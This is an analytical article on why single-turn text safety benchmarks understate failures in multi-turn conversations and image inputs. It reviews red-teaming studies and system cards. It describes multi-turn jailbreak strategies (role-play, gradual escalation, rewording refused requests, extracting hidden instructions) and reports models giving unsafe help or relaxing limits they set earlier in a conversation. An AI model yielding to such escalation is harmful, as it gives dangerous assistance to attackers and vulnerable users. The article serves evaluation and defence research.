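# Safety failures in multi-turn conversations and image inputs that single-turn text scores miss

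## What single-turn text safety scores measure

A safety score for a language model summarises how the model responds to requests that could lead to harm, such as a request for help with a violent crime. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, companies consult them when choosing one, and standards bodies draw on them when writing policy. Most published scores come from single-turn text tests, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. A tester sends the model one text message, the model writes one reply, and a grader, who may be a person or another model, decides whether the reply is acceptable. The score is the share of prompts that get an acceptable reply.

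People also hold conversations in which later messages depend on earlier ones, and send photographs or screenshots to vision-language models, which take both images and text as input and reply in text. The interaction format is the form of the input, which can be a single text prompt, a conversation, text with an image, or a conversation with images. A model may behave better or worse in one format than in another, and testing only one format cannot show which.

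### From prompt to percentage

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academic researchers that builds AI benchmarks, runs AILuminate, one of the most prominent single-turn tests. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0, which starts from a written standard that names 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, privacy, and hate. The standard separates acceptable from unacceptable replies in each category. For instance, a reply may describe violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse it.

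Contractors then wrote prompts to fit the standard. The official English set has 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per category, and developers can use a practice set of the same size to look for problems beforehand. The writers imagined two types of user, both malicious or vulnerable. One asks for harmful material directly, while the other knows a little about AI safety and gives a misleading justification for the request. MLCommons keeps the official prompts confidential so that developers cannot tune their models to them.

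Secondary accounts often give a different size for this prompt bank. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the networking company Cisco, puts it at over 43,000 prompts across 12 hazard categories. The makers report 24,000 English prompts across both sets, and use only half of them to produce the official score. The larger number probably comes from an earlier prototype. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes 43,090 prompts generated from templates, covering seven hazard categories, and warns against using the prototype to assess the safety of real systems.

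Software sends each prompt to the system, records the reply, and passes both to the grader. Human graders would be the most accurate, but they are slow and their judgments are hard to repeat, so AILuminate uses several language models that grade each reply jointly. MLCommons tuned some of these models on replies that three human raters had labelled by majority vote. It does not disclose which models it uses, because a developer who knew could filter a system's output through the same models and get a perfect score even if the system was not perfectly safe.

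The final step is a division:

violation rate = (number of violating replies ÷ total number of replies) × 100%

The violation rate is the share of tested cases in which the output breaks the test's safety policy. If 120 of 12,000 replies broke the policy, the violation rate would be 1% and the safety score 99%. AILuminate converts the rate into one of five grades, most of which depend on how the system compares with a reference. MLCommons sets the reference as the worse result of the two best-scoring models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights. A system with at most half the reference's violation rate gets "Very Good", one with a similar rate gets "Good", and one with at least three times the rate gets "Poor". Only "Excellent" has a fixed threshold. It requires a violation rate below 0.1%, which no system had reached when the paper came out.

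A model could meet that bar by declining every prompt, since a refusal never counts as a violation, so some developers also measure over-refusal, which is declining legitimate requests. Anthropic does so in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (a system card reports a developer's tests of a new model). Fable 5.1 declined 0% of benign single-turn prompts when testers ran it without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its consumer product.

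HarmBench, an academic benchmark from 2024, follows the same path from prompt to percentage but has a different purpose. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, wanted to compare methods of automated red teaming, which means using software to search for inputs that make a model misbehave. They wrote 510 harmful behaviours that a model ought not to exhibit and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. For a given behaviour, the attack method produces a set of test inputs. The model answers each one, and a classifier marks the answer 1 if the attack worked and 0 if it did not. The average of those marks is the attack success rate, or ASR:

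ASR = (1/N) × Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

Here y is the behaviour, xᵢ is one of the N test inputs, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to it, and c is the classifier's mark. ASR is the violation rate on inputs written to provoke violations. Mazeika and colleagues count an attack as successful if the model exhibited the behaviour or clearly tried to. An attack that requests malicious code counts as successful even if the code has bugs, so a weak model doesn't look safe just because it is incompetent.

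HarmBench is a single-turn benchmark, as Conley and Chang describe it, but it includes images as well as text. Of its 510 behaviours, 400 are text and 110 pair a request with an image. Anyone quoting a HarmBench figure therefore needs to check whether it covers the text behaviours, the image behaviours or both.

### What AILuminate's makers say it leaves out

MLCommons states on its AILuminate page that "the current version supports only single turn conversations". According to MLCommons, the benchmark therefore covers only hazards that arise directly from the content of a reply and omits those "that require a longer context or repeated interactions", such as bias. Ghosh and colleagues give a more specific list of what the benchmark omits, which includes hazards that emerge over an extended dialogue, risks that depend on context, and the cumulative effect of repeated use.

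Neither of the test's two imagined users is an expert who adapts to the model's answers, and Ghosh and colleagues expect that such a person would get unsafe replies at a substantially higher rate. The prompts also do not come from recorded use. MLCommons states in its notes on published results that "they are not real prompts", and it warns of considerable variance between test outcomes and actual behaviour.

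MLCommons has since added images to part of the AILuminate family, but the general safety grade still covers only single text prompts. A draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to bypass a model's safeguards, compares each model's ordinary safety score with its score under attack. For this draft, MLCommons reports testing 39 models on 1,200 text prompts and five vision-language models on 400 prompts that combine text with an image. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports 59,624 test prompts and 477 test images across the whole family.

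### Hidden stratification

Medical imaging researchers ran into a related problem before chatbots were common. A test that reports only one average can hide a high error rate in a stratum, or subgroup of inputs. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) named this problem hidden stratification, meaning that the data contain unrecognised subsets of cases that may affect how a model performs and what happens to patients.

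Their most striking case is a chest X-ray model's detection of collapsed lungs. They measured it by AUC, which is 1.0 for a model that always ranks a diseased case above a healthy one and 0.5 for a model that guesses. The model scored 0.87 on collapsed lungs overall. A radiologist on the team reviewed its mistakes and found that many of the missed cases lacked a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. The team then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether a drain was visible. The AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

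The patients without a drain most needed the diagnosis, because an untreated collapsed lung can kill and a treated one is usually benign. But 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set already had a drain, so the average mostly reflected the easy and less urgent cases. Someone who approved the model based on the 0.87 would not have known about its weakness on patients without a drain.

A second dataset shows how little a small subgroup can affect an overall score. A model for detecting hip fractures found 98.1% of the 643 fractures in its test, but only 90% of the 38 subtle ones. The roughly four subtle fractures it missed lowered the overall figure by only about 0.6 percentage points, so a reader who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect that subtle fractures were so much harder for the model than the rest.

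The finding is well enough supported to have shaped professional advice. The pathology guidelines *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* tell developers to evaluate each relevant subset independently, and note that performance on subsets matters for approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. However, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that clinically important failures do not always match the available labels, so developers may still not know which subgroups to check.

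HarmBench includes 100 "contextual" behaviours, in which a passage of background material accompanies the request. Mazeika and colleagues found a considerably higher attack success rate on these than on its other kinds of behaviour. A single average over all the text behaviours would hide that difference.

The analogy with interaction formats is useful but loose. Labeling the X-ray subgroups takes a radiologist, but anyone can see whether an input contains an image or follows earlier turns. The X-ray test set also included patients without drains, so their results counted toward the average and a careful auditor could recover them. A single-turn text test contains no multi-turn conversations or images, so no reanalysis of its data can produce a violation rate for them. The arithmetic carries over from the imaging work, but that work gives no reason to think that chatbots fail for the same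 causes as X-ray models.

### Combining the formats

Suppose the violation rate in every format were known. The overall violation rate would be the average of those rates, with each format counted in proportion to how much people use it:

P = Σ wₛ × pₛ

In this formula, s is a format, wₛ is that format's share of use, pₛ is its violation rate, and P is the violation rate across all use. The shares add up to 100% and make up the format mix.

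An invented example shows what the formula does. The numbers below describe no real model.

| Interaction format | Share of use | Violation rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single text prompt | 80% | 1% | 0.8 points |
| Conversation | 15% | 10% | 1.5 points |
| Image input | 5% | 8% | 0.4 points |
| All use | 100% | | 2.7% |

The developer of this imaginary model publishes a violation rate of 1% from a single-turn text test. The rate across all use is 2.7%, nearly three times as high. Multi-turn conversations make up 15% of use but account for more than half of all violations. The gap looks small when the results are given as safety scores of 99% and 97.3%, which is one reason to compare violation rates when scores are close to 100%.

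Because the shares add up to 100%, the gap between the overall rate and the published one can be written on its own:

P − p₁ = Σ wₛ × (pₛ − p₁), summed over every format except the single text prompt

Here p₁ is the violation rate for single text prompts. Each other format widens the gap by its share of use times the amount by which its rate exceeds the published rate. In the example, conversations add 1.35 points (15% of 9) and images add 0.35 (5% of 7), so the published figure is 1.7 points too low. A format with a lower rate than the published one would narrow the gap.

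With real data, the share of requests in each format and the violation rates must describe the same kind of request. Nearly every AILuminate prompt comes from an imagined user who is malicious or vulnerable, so a violation rate of 1% on that test does not mean that 1% of everyday messages lead to a harmful reply. Rates from hazardous prompts should be combined with the share of hazardous requests in each format, which may differ a good deal from the shares in all traffic. A single text prompt also gives only one chance of a violation, while a conversation gives several, so a tester who fails a whole conversation for one bad reply is measuring a different rate from one who marks each reply.

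The average is also the wrong measure of the risk from a determined attacker, who picks the format that works rather than spreading requests across formats as ordinary users do. For such an attacker, the relevant figure in the example is close to 10%, however rare multi-turn conversations are among other users.

### The argument and where it can fail

The claim that single-turn text scores overstate safety rests on three premises:

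1. The published score comes from one format, the single text prompt.
2. The model's violation rate is higher in the other formats.
3. The other formats make up a material share of the model's use.

If all three premises hold, the overall violation rate is materially higher than the published one. MLCommons itself says that the first holds for AILuminate's general safety grade. The other two are empirical, and whether they hold can vary from model to model.

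A single-turn score overstates a model's safety if the other formats, weighted by their use, have a higher average violation rate than single text prompts, even if some of those formats have a lower one. Conley and Chang compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models and found differences in both directions, from 55 percentage points higher in conversations for Google's Gemini 3 Pro to 35 points lower for Amazon's Nova Lite. If the model in the invented example violated the policy in only 0.5% of conversations and 1% of image inputs, with the same format mix, its overall rate would fall to about 0.93%, slightly below the published 1%, and the single-turn score would understate its safety. A model that does better in conversations and worse with images could be safer or less safe overall than its single-turn score suggests, depending on which of the two its users prefer.

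The premise about use can fail just as easily. If the violation rates are the original ones but 99% of a service's inputs are single text prompts, with conversations and images making up half a percent each, the overall rate is 1.08%. For most purposes, the published 1% describes that service well. The mix of formats depends on the deployment, not the model. The same model's published score would be a good guide to its safety in a tool that summarises one document at a time, but might be a poor one in a companion app whose users talk to it for hours.

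A format that accounts for a small share of use has little effect on the average violation rate, but the people who use it still face that format's own rate. In the service just described, that rate is 10% for someone who holds a conversation. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues raised a similar concern about medicine, where serious disease tends to be rarer than mild disease, so poor results in a minority of cases can do disproportionate harm.

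### A correct score, read too widely

Single-turn scores can be wrong even for the format the testers examined. Ghosh and colleagues consider grader error the largest source of uncertainty in AILuminate. They built the grader to miss as few violations as possible, so it also flags many acceptable replies, and the measured violation rate is probably too high. The resulting error band can span more than one grade, although the reference systems go through the same grader, which offsets much of the bias. Mazeika and colleagues found that, under the cruder graders of earlier studies, the number of words a model was allowed to generate could change the attack success rate by up to 30%. Better graders, more prompts and fixed settings reduce these errors.

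None of those repairs adds the missing formats. A prompt bank ten times as large would estimate the violation rate for single text prompts more precisely, but it would still contain no conversations. In the invented example, the published 1% is exactly right for single text prompts, but a reader would be wrong to take it as the violation rate for everything people do with the model.

The way benchmarks present their results makes this mistake easy. AILuminate condenses 12,000 replies into one top-level grade, which Ghosh and colleagues intend to help non-technical readers answer yes-or-no questions such as "Should I release this system?" Someone asking that question cares about the whole product, including its conversations and any images it accepts. The paper also says that the results apply strictly to specific hazard categories and use cases, but people can repeat a one-word grade more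 easily than the conditions attached to it.

Reporting a separate score for each format can reveal failures that single-turn text scores miss, and some developers already do this. Anthropic's September 2026 system card reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.30% on single-turn requests about suicide and self-harm and 60% (±14 points) on multi-turn conversations about the same subject, both without the consumer product's added instructions. The difference can't all be attributed to format, because the conversations used different scenarios and the model had to respond appropriately throughout a conversation for it to count as a success. Isolating the effect of format requires a matched test, which keeps the underlying request the same and changes only the format.

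## Violation rates under multi-turn escalation

In multi-turn escalation, a conversation moves towards a harmful request over several turns. A user might open with an innocent question, build on the model's answers, and reword whatever the model declines. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluates models, reported that human testers got past models' defences more than 70% of the time over several turns, while automated single-turn attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. In newer tests, which cover more models, most models fail more often in conversations than in single-turn tests, some far more often, but a few fail less often.

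### Cisco's test of 15 closed models

Conley and Chang published the Cisco study in May 2026. Its 15 closed models, which customers can use online but cannot download, came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast counts as two of the 15 because the study covers it with and without its reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it replies.

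In the single-turn half, each model received 2,006 prompts (30,090 in all), and each prompt either succeeded as an attack or failed. In the multi-turn half, the attacker could adapt to the model's replies, for instance by rephrasing a refused request or spreading a task over several messages. This half had 6,986 attacks in 1,456 conversations, or about 4.8 per conversation. The single-turn ASR is therefore the share of prompts that succeeded, and the multi-turn ASR is the share of attacks, not conversations, that succeeded.

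The table lists the eight models whose two rates differ by more than 15 percentage points, along with Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest single-turn rate of all the models.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
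| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

The rate rose in at least ten of the 15 cases, including all five Claude models, whose rates went from 2.19–3.64% on single prompts to 11.16–16.20% in conversations. It fell by 26 points or more in all three of Amazon's Nova models.

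A model's single-turn and multi-turn violation rates are a better guide to its safety than the ratio between them, because a model that starts near zero can show a large multiple and still be one of the safer choices. GPT-5.4's rate rose ninefold and Gemini 3 Pro's fourfold, yet Gemini 3 Pro failed on about three times as many multi-turn attacks. Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose fivefold and was still the second lowest of the 15.

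Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning failed on similar shares of single-turn attacks, 34.05% and 34.15%. In multi-turn attacks, Nova 2 Lite failed on 7.89% and Grok 4.1 Fast on 88.30%. A buyer who saw only the single-turn rates would think the two models equally safe.

Conley and Chang also sorted the multi-turn attacks into five families of strategy. Across all the models, role-play, in which the attacker asks the model to adopt a persona, succeeded most often, at 29.89%. Gradual escalation, the strategy this kind of testing is best known for, succeeded least often, at 20.04%. The model mattered far more than the strategy. Within each family of strategy, success rates against the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points.

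Turning on Grok's reasoning mode cut its multi-turn violation rate from 88.30% to 43.47%. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because the model, attacks and testing software stayed the same. The single-turn rate fell less, from 34.15% to 23.98%, so someone who tested only single prompts would have seen that reasoning helps but badly underestimated how much. The result comes from one model, so it does not establish that reasoning protects models in general.

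### How far the Cisco figures can be trusted

Conley and Chang deliberately used hard prompts, mixing broad coverage with prompts that already had high success rates. They warn against treating the results, such as the 73.35% of these attacks that worked on Gemini 3 Pro, as estimates of how often models cause harm in real use.

The two halves of the study also used different prompt banks. The single-turn prompts apply fixed manipulations, such as paraphrase or impersonation, and the models did worst on hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The multi-turn attacks follow the five conversational strategies and use a separate list of subjects, which includes murder and attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions. If a model's violation rate differs between the halves, the cause could be the extra turns, the different subjects or the different style of attack.

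A difference in difficulty between the prompt banks cannot explain everything, because it should have moved every model's rate in the same direction. Gemini 3 Pro and Nova Lite were tested on the same two banks, and their rates moved 90 points apart. Some models must therefore be weak against something in one bank that others resist. It is less certain that this something is the conversation itself. The Nova models may be unusually vulnerable to the manipulations in the single-turn prompts, in which case their low multi-turn rates are little evidence of how they handle long conversations.

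Sampling error is a smaller worry for the main results. Each model faced about 466 attacks on average. If every attack were an independent trial, the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.5's multi-turn rate would be roughly 3 percentage points. But attacks in the same conversation probably tend to succeed or fail together, and there were only about 97 conversations per model. Counting each conversation as a single trial doubles the margin to about 6 points. Even then, the low end of the range is about 5%, well above the model's 2.19% on single prompts. The same margin makes it unwise to rank the seven models whose multi-turn rates lie between 11% and 17%. Results for individual subjects are even less reliable, since most are based on five attacks per model.

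Grading is harder to assess. Conley and Chang used the success or failure marks from an existing Cisco dataset without regrading the replies. They don't report how often graders agreed, and they defer to the dataset's original process for the mix of human and automated review. If the graders were more lenient or stricter with long conversations than with single replies, the error would look like an effect of format.

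The tests also left out the system prompts (instructions that a developer places before the user's first message), content filters and other controls that a finished product may add. The figures are therefore most relevant to a company planning to build on one of these models, and less so to a person using a chatbot whose maker has added its own protections.

Cisco has a commercial interest in the findings. In its blog post on the study, it argues that if no model is safe against repeated attack, protection has to come from outside the model, and it says the findings are meant to inform its own product, Cisco AI Defense. The post also draws on Cisco's earlier study of eight open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. In that study, multi-turn rates were two to ten times the single-turn rates and reached 92.78% for Mistral Large 2.

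Cisco concludes from the two studies that vulnerability in conversations is "a structural property of the current frontier". That is fair if it means that every model tested gave way to some multi-turn attacks, but if it means that conversations make every model less safe, it conflicts with Cisco's own results for the three Nova models. The prominence Cisco gave those results is also a reason to take the study seriously despite the company's commercial interest, since a vendor looking only for alarming numbers would have had little reason to highlight them.

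### Where the 71% increase comes from

Both the study and the blog post cite earlier research that found a 71% increase in vulnerability after five turns. The figure comes from Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues at Amazon (2025), who built software that holds adversarial conversations without a human tester, described in *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*. Each conversation opens with a message on a sensitive subject, written by either a person or a language model. A language model then reads the conversation so far and writes the user's next message on the same subject, until the conversation has five turns. Another model judges whether each reply is safe.

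In English, the attack success rate rose from 21% after the first turn to 36% after the fifth. The 71% figure is the relative increase. The absolute increase is 15 percentage points, which is smaller than the change for five of the models in Cisco's study. Without the baseline, readers could easily mistake the 71% for the share of conversations that ended in a violation, or for a rise of 71 percentage points.

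The figure is also an average over just four models, all from 2024: two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1, Mistral Large 2 and Cohere's Command R+. Singhania and colleagues tested two smaller Llama models too, but left them out of the average because they performed so poorly on safety.

This comparison is closer to a matched test than Cisco's, because both rates come from the same conversations, on the same subjects, with the same grader. But the rate cannot fall from one turn to the next, because a conversation counts as a successful attack at turn five if the model gave an unsafe reply at that turn or any earlier one. The test therefore could never produce a result like Nova Lite's, with a lower rate in conversations than on single prompts, and we learn very little from the rise alone. The size of the rise is more informative, although part of it may reflect extra chances to fail rather than any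 effect of the conversation.

Most of the increase came early. Across the languages the team tested, the violation rate grew by 30% to 40% between the first and second turns, but by only 5% to 7% between the fourth and fifth. It was still rising at that point, so longer conversations might have pushed it higher.

The baseline is also weak because its opening messages were written to start a conversation. Singhania and colleagues note that ordinary single-turn attacks have to be more direct and aggressive because the attacker gets only one try. An attacker limited to one message would write a different one, which might succeed more or less than 21% of the time.

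In these tests, models that refused the opening message rarely produced a violation later. Across all six models and seven languages, the model refused the opening message in 29% of conversations, and only 6.64% of those conversations went on to produce a violation. The rate for all conversations was 54.7%, which implies that about three quarters of the conversations without an initial refusal ended in a violation. The software did not rewrite refused messages, so the refusal stayed in the conversation history, which the team suggests made later attempts less likely to succeed. An attacker who reworks refused requests, as some in Cisco's study did, might get further.

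Changing the language had almost as large a relative effect as adding four turns. The violation rate on the first turn was 21% in English and 34% in Japanese, and it rose to 62% after five turns in Japanese. The paper's most striking number, a 195% increase, compares one turn in English with five turns in Japanese, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of additional turns alone.

All of these rates depend heavily on the grader. When Singhania and colleagues replaced their main grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Llama Guard 3, a model that Meta trained to classify unsafe content, the measured rates fell to between a fifth and a quarter of what they had been. A manual check suggested that Llama Guard was missing many real violations. Changing the grader affected the results more than adding turns did, which is a good reason not to compare absolute rates across studies. It also adds to the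 doubt about Cisco's figures, because the accuracy of their grading is unknown.

*SafeDialBench* (Cao, Jing and colleagues, 2025) tests 19 models with 4,053 adversarial dialogues of three to ten turns, in English and Chinese. People wrote the user's side of each dialogue while talking to one of three chatbots, and the models under test then received these dialogues as conversation history. Every model therefore faces the same conversation, which makes comparisons between models fairer. But the user's messages respond to what a different chatbot said, so the attack can't adapt to the model being tested.

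In this benchmark, a grader marks each reply from 1 to 10, and the lowest mark becomes the score for the whole dialogue. Cao and colleagues argue that one compromised reply can undermine an entire conversation. That is a sensible standard for safety, but the score doesn't show which turn the model failed at, and longer dialogues offer more chances of a low mark. The highest attack success rate was 69.60%, for Baichuan2-7B-Chat, a small Chinese model. This shows that the model is easy to attack in conversation, but without a single-turn rate on the same requests, we can't tell whether conversation made it easier.

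### Anthropic's separate scores

Developers' own reports provide another check on the pattern. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 and its July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 both give single-turn and multi-turn results separately. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Their tests ran without those safeguards, so the results without a system prompt apply to both.

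The single-turn test sends harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages and counts the replies that do not help with the harm. For the multi-turn test, Anthropic's policy experts describe an imaginary user, including their aims and tactics. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, plays that user and tries to steer the conversation gradually towards something harmful.

The next table shows failure rates, which are 100% minus the scores Anthropic reports. "API" means the model on its own, as a software developer would get it, and claude.ai is Anthropic's consumer product, which adds a system prompt.

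| Test | Fable 5.1, API | Fable 5.1, claude.ai | Opus 5, API | Opus 5, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful requests, single-turn | 5.33% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Child safety, single-turn | 0.10% | 0.02% | 0% | 0% |
| Child safety, conversations | 16% | 0% | 14% | 1% |
| Suicide and self-harm, single-turn | 0.70% | 0% | 0.72% | 0% |
| Suicide and self-harm, conversations | 40% | 6% | 31% | 10% |

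On the API, both models failed far more often in conversations than on single prompts about the same subject. The differences are larger than the one Conley and Chang found for Claude Opus 4.5, but the two sets of figures are not comparable. Cisco counted each attack, while Anthropic fails a whole conversation for one inappropriate reply. Anthropic also requires more of an appropriate reply than refusing to help with harm. For example, its reviewers criticised Opus 5 for giving long, roundabout answers to people in distress, which few attackers would count as a success.

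Anthropic warns against comparing scores between risk areas because each has its own marking scheme. The 40% for self-harm and the 16% for child safety are therefore not evidence that Fable 5.1 handles self-harm worse. The scenarios and marking also differ between the single-turn and multi-turn tests, so the gaps within an area do not isolate the effect of having multiple turns.

The two formats also gave different results on whether the newest model was an improvement. On single-turn harmful requests without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 failed 5.33% of the time, compared with 2.91% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. Most of the decline relative to Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs, where Mythos 5.1 would refuse the explicit request and then give practical detail meant to reduce harm. Anthropic describes its grading here as deliberately conservative, and many of the failing replies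 actively discouraged drug use.

In multi-turn conversations, Mythos 5.1 did about as well as Mythos 5 overall, though it was worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. It failed 16% of the child safety conversations, against 11% for Mythos 5, and 40% of the self-harm conversations, against 46%. The margins of error are 5 or 6 points for the child safety rates and 14 points for the self-harm rates, so neither difference is strong evidence of a change. Someone who saw only the single-turn scores would conclude that the model had become clearly less safe, but the multi-turn scores show little overall change.

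Only figures from the same Anthropic card can be safely compared, because the company updates its tests between reports. Fable 5 failed 1.49% of single-turn harmful requests on claude.ai in the July card and 0.46% in the September card, although it had not been retrained. That threefold drop is larger than many of the differences between one model and the next. Anthropic attributes such shifts to routine changes in the evaluations. The 5.1 results also no longer cover Anthropic's newest model, since *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced an upgrade on 9 November.

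### What a system prompt changes

On claude.ai, the system prompt cut Fable 5.1's failure rate on single-turn harmful requests from 5.33% to 0.47%. In multi-turn conversations, it cut the failure rate from 40% to 6% on suicide and self-harm, and from 16% to zero on child safety. The gap between single-turn and multi-turn failure rates also shrank. For suicide and self-harm, the gap fell from about 39 percentage points to 6, which is close to the margin of error for the conversations.

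Before the release of Opus 5, Anthropic revised the prompt to address faults that its reviewers had noticed, adding instructions not to name methods of suicide or self-harm, not to suggest substitutes that involve physical discomfort, and to keep replies short where appropriate. Part of the improvement may therefore reflect a prompt written with these tests in mind, and the prompt might help less in conversations that go wrong in ways the reviewers had not seen. The prompt increased over-refusal only slightly. Fable 5.1 declined 0.34% of legitimate single-turn requests on sensitive subjects with the prompt and none without it.

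Cisco's Conley and Chang tested models without system prompts, so their 11.16% for Claude Opus 4.5 corresponds to the API columns in the table above. If that model responds to system-prompt instructions as its successors do, its rate in the consumer product would probably be much lower. A company that builds on the API gets this benefit only if it writes similar instructions, which Anthropic encourages developers to do.

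Anthropic was testing its own product, and it has as much reason to show that its safeguards work as Cisco has to show that models need outside protection. Despite these opposing interests, both found that Claude models failed more often in conversations than in single-turn tests. The Cisco study also covers models from Anthropic's competitors, and Anthropic's adds results with a product's instructions in place.

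Anthropic's reviewers also read the conversations and found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes helped before it had established what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the same conversation. It was slightly more willing than Mythos 5 to speak as an extremist when the user presented the request as an academic or historical exercise. However, the reviewers found that it still declined the most dangerous steps. In one test about political influence campaigns, it helped with ordinary messaging but refused to produce the posting schedule or fake account histories that would have made the accounts look independent.

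A model can also respond more safely as a conversation continues. When a simulated user asked Opus 5 to research how abusers groom children, the model assumed good intentions and gave an answer about prevention that Anthropic considered too detailed. The model refused as later messages made the user's bad intentions clearer. A single-turn test would have recorded only the first answer.

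## Whether extra turns or extra attempts cause the increase

A conversation gives a model more chances to fail than a single prompt does, so a higher violation rate in conversations does not prove that conversation weakens the model's safeguards. An attacker who sent the same number of prompts, each in a new chat, might do equally well. At least five differences between single-turn and multi-turn tests could raise the multi-turn rate, and a tester can isolate each one by holding the others fixed.

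| Possible cause | How it could raise the multi-turn rate | Control that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| More tries | Every reply is another chance of a violation | Equal attempt budgets (the number of tries before the tester scores a case), with a fresh conversation for each single-turn retry |
| Adaptation | The attacker reads a reply and changes approach | Let the single-turn attacker learn from earlier replies too, while the model sees only the new prompt |
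| Accumulated context | Earlier messages change how the model treats the next one | Send the same final request with and without the history |
| Different requests | The multi-turn test may ask for things the model gives more readily | Use one list of underlying requests for both formats |
| Different grading | The grader may be stricter with conversations, or fail a whole conversation for one reply | Use the same grader, policy and unit of scoring for both |

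### What retries alone would do

Suppose that each try has a probability p of producing a violation and that the tries are independent. All n tries pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

probability of at least one violation = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74% of the prompts in Cisco's single-turn test. At that rate, the chance of at least one violation would be about 13% in five tries and 24% in ten. A tester who counted ten tries as one case would report a rate nearly nine times as high, even though the model's safeguards had not weakened.

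This is only an illustration. The ten-try figure happens to be close to the 24.68% that Cisco measured for GPT-5.4 in conversations, but the formula does not explain Cisco's result. Cisco counted attacks rather than conversations, so its figure does not automatically rise as a conversation gets longer.

The formula also assumes that every prompt is equally likely to cause a violation. If 2.74% of prompts always cause one and the rest never do, the single-try rate is the same but retrying changes nothing. The table compares three invented models that would score the same on a single-try test.

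| Pattern of failures | One try | Five tries | Ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 2.74% of the time | 2.74% | 13.0% | 24.3% |
| 5.48% of prompts fail half the time, the rest never | 2.74% | 5.3% | 5.5% |
| 2.74% of prompts always fail, the rest never | 2.74% | 2.74% | 2.74% |

Real models fall between the extremes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) finds that the success rate over repeated tries on any one prompt follows the simple formula. The average over a whole dataset rises more slowly because single-try success rates differ between prompts, and many are very small.

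*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a forecasting method by modeling the spread of success rates across prompts with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities. After many tries, the share of prompts that have still not produced a violation shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of tries. When many prompts have almost no chance of success, α is small and retries help the attacker little. From 100 tries per prompt, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries to within about two percentage points on average, while a simpler baseline was off by 12. In one test on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack method that did worse than another on the first try was doing better by the fifteenth. A single-try success rate is therefore not enough to predict the effect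 of retries, or to rank attacks by their success after many tries.

Turns within a conversation aren't independent either, since the model sees what came before. *TRACE* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the formula that does not need independence. If the chance of a violation at each turn, given that none has happened yet, is always at least p, then the probability of at least one violation in T turns is at least 1 − (1 − p)^T. This condition is hard to meet with a p above zero. In the last row of the table, a prompt that gets one safe reply will never fail, so p is zero and the bound is useless.

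The Amazon study by Singhania and colleagues shows that turns in real conversations can be far from independent. Five independent tries at its first-turn rate of 21% would have given 69%, but the measured rate after five turns was 36%, so extra chances could account for all of the rise. Context may still have weakened the models on some subjects if they resisted nearly all attacks on others, regardless of the number of turns.

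### OpenAI's attempt-budget test

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a multi-turn test whose result depends on the number of attempts. Attackers derived from the company's internal red-teaming probe the model, read its answers and adjust their strategy over several turns. OpenAI scores the replies by whether they could meaningfully help someone do harm. At a budget of n attempts, the model passes only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n attacks. A model that first gives unsafe assistance on the tenth attack therefore passes at a budget of nine but fails at ten.

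The pass rate can only stay level or fall as the budget grows. A steep fall means that retries keep exposing new weaknesses, while a nearly flat curve means that a few cases account for most failures. Comparing the pass rate at a budget of one with a single-turn test on the same requests would show the effect of the conversation separately from that of the retries.

OpenAI's single-turn jailbreak test is not matched in this way. It uses a fixed set of prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. As OpenAI acknowledges, older models do worse on prompts designed to break them, so the test also exaggerates how much newer models have improved.

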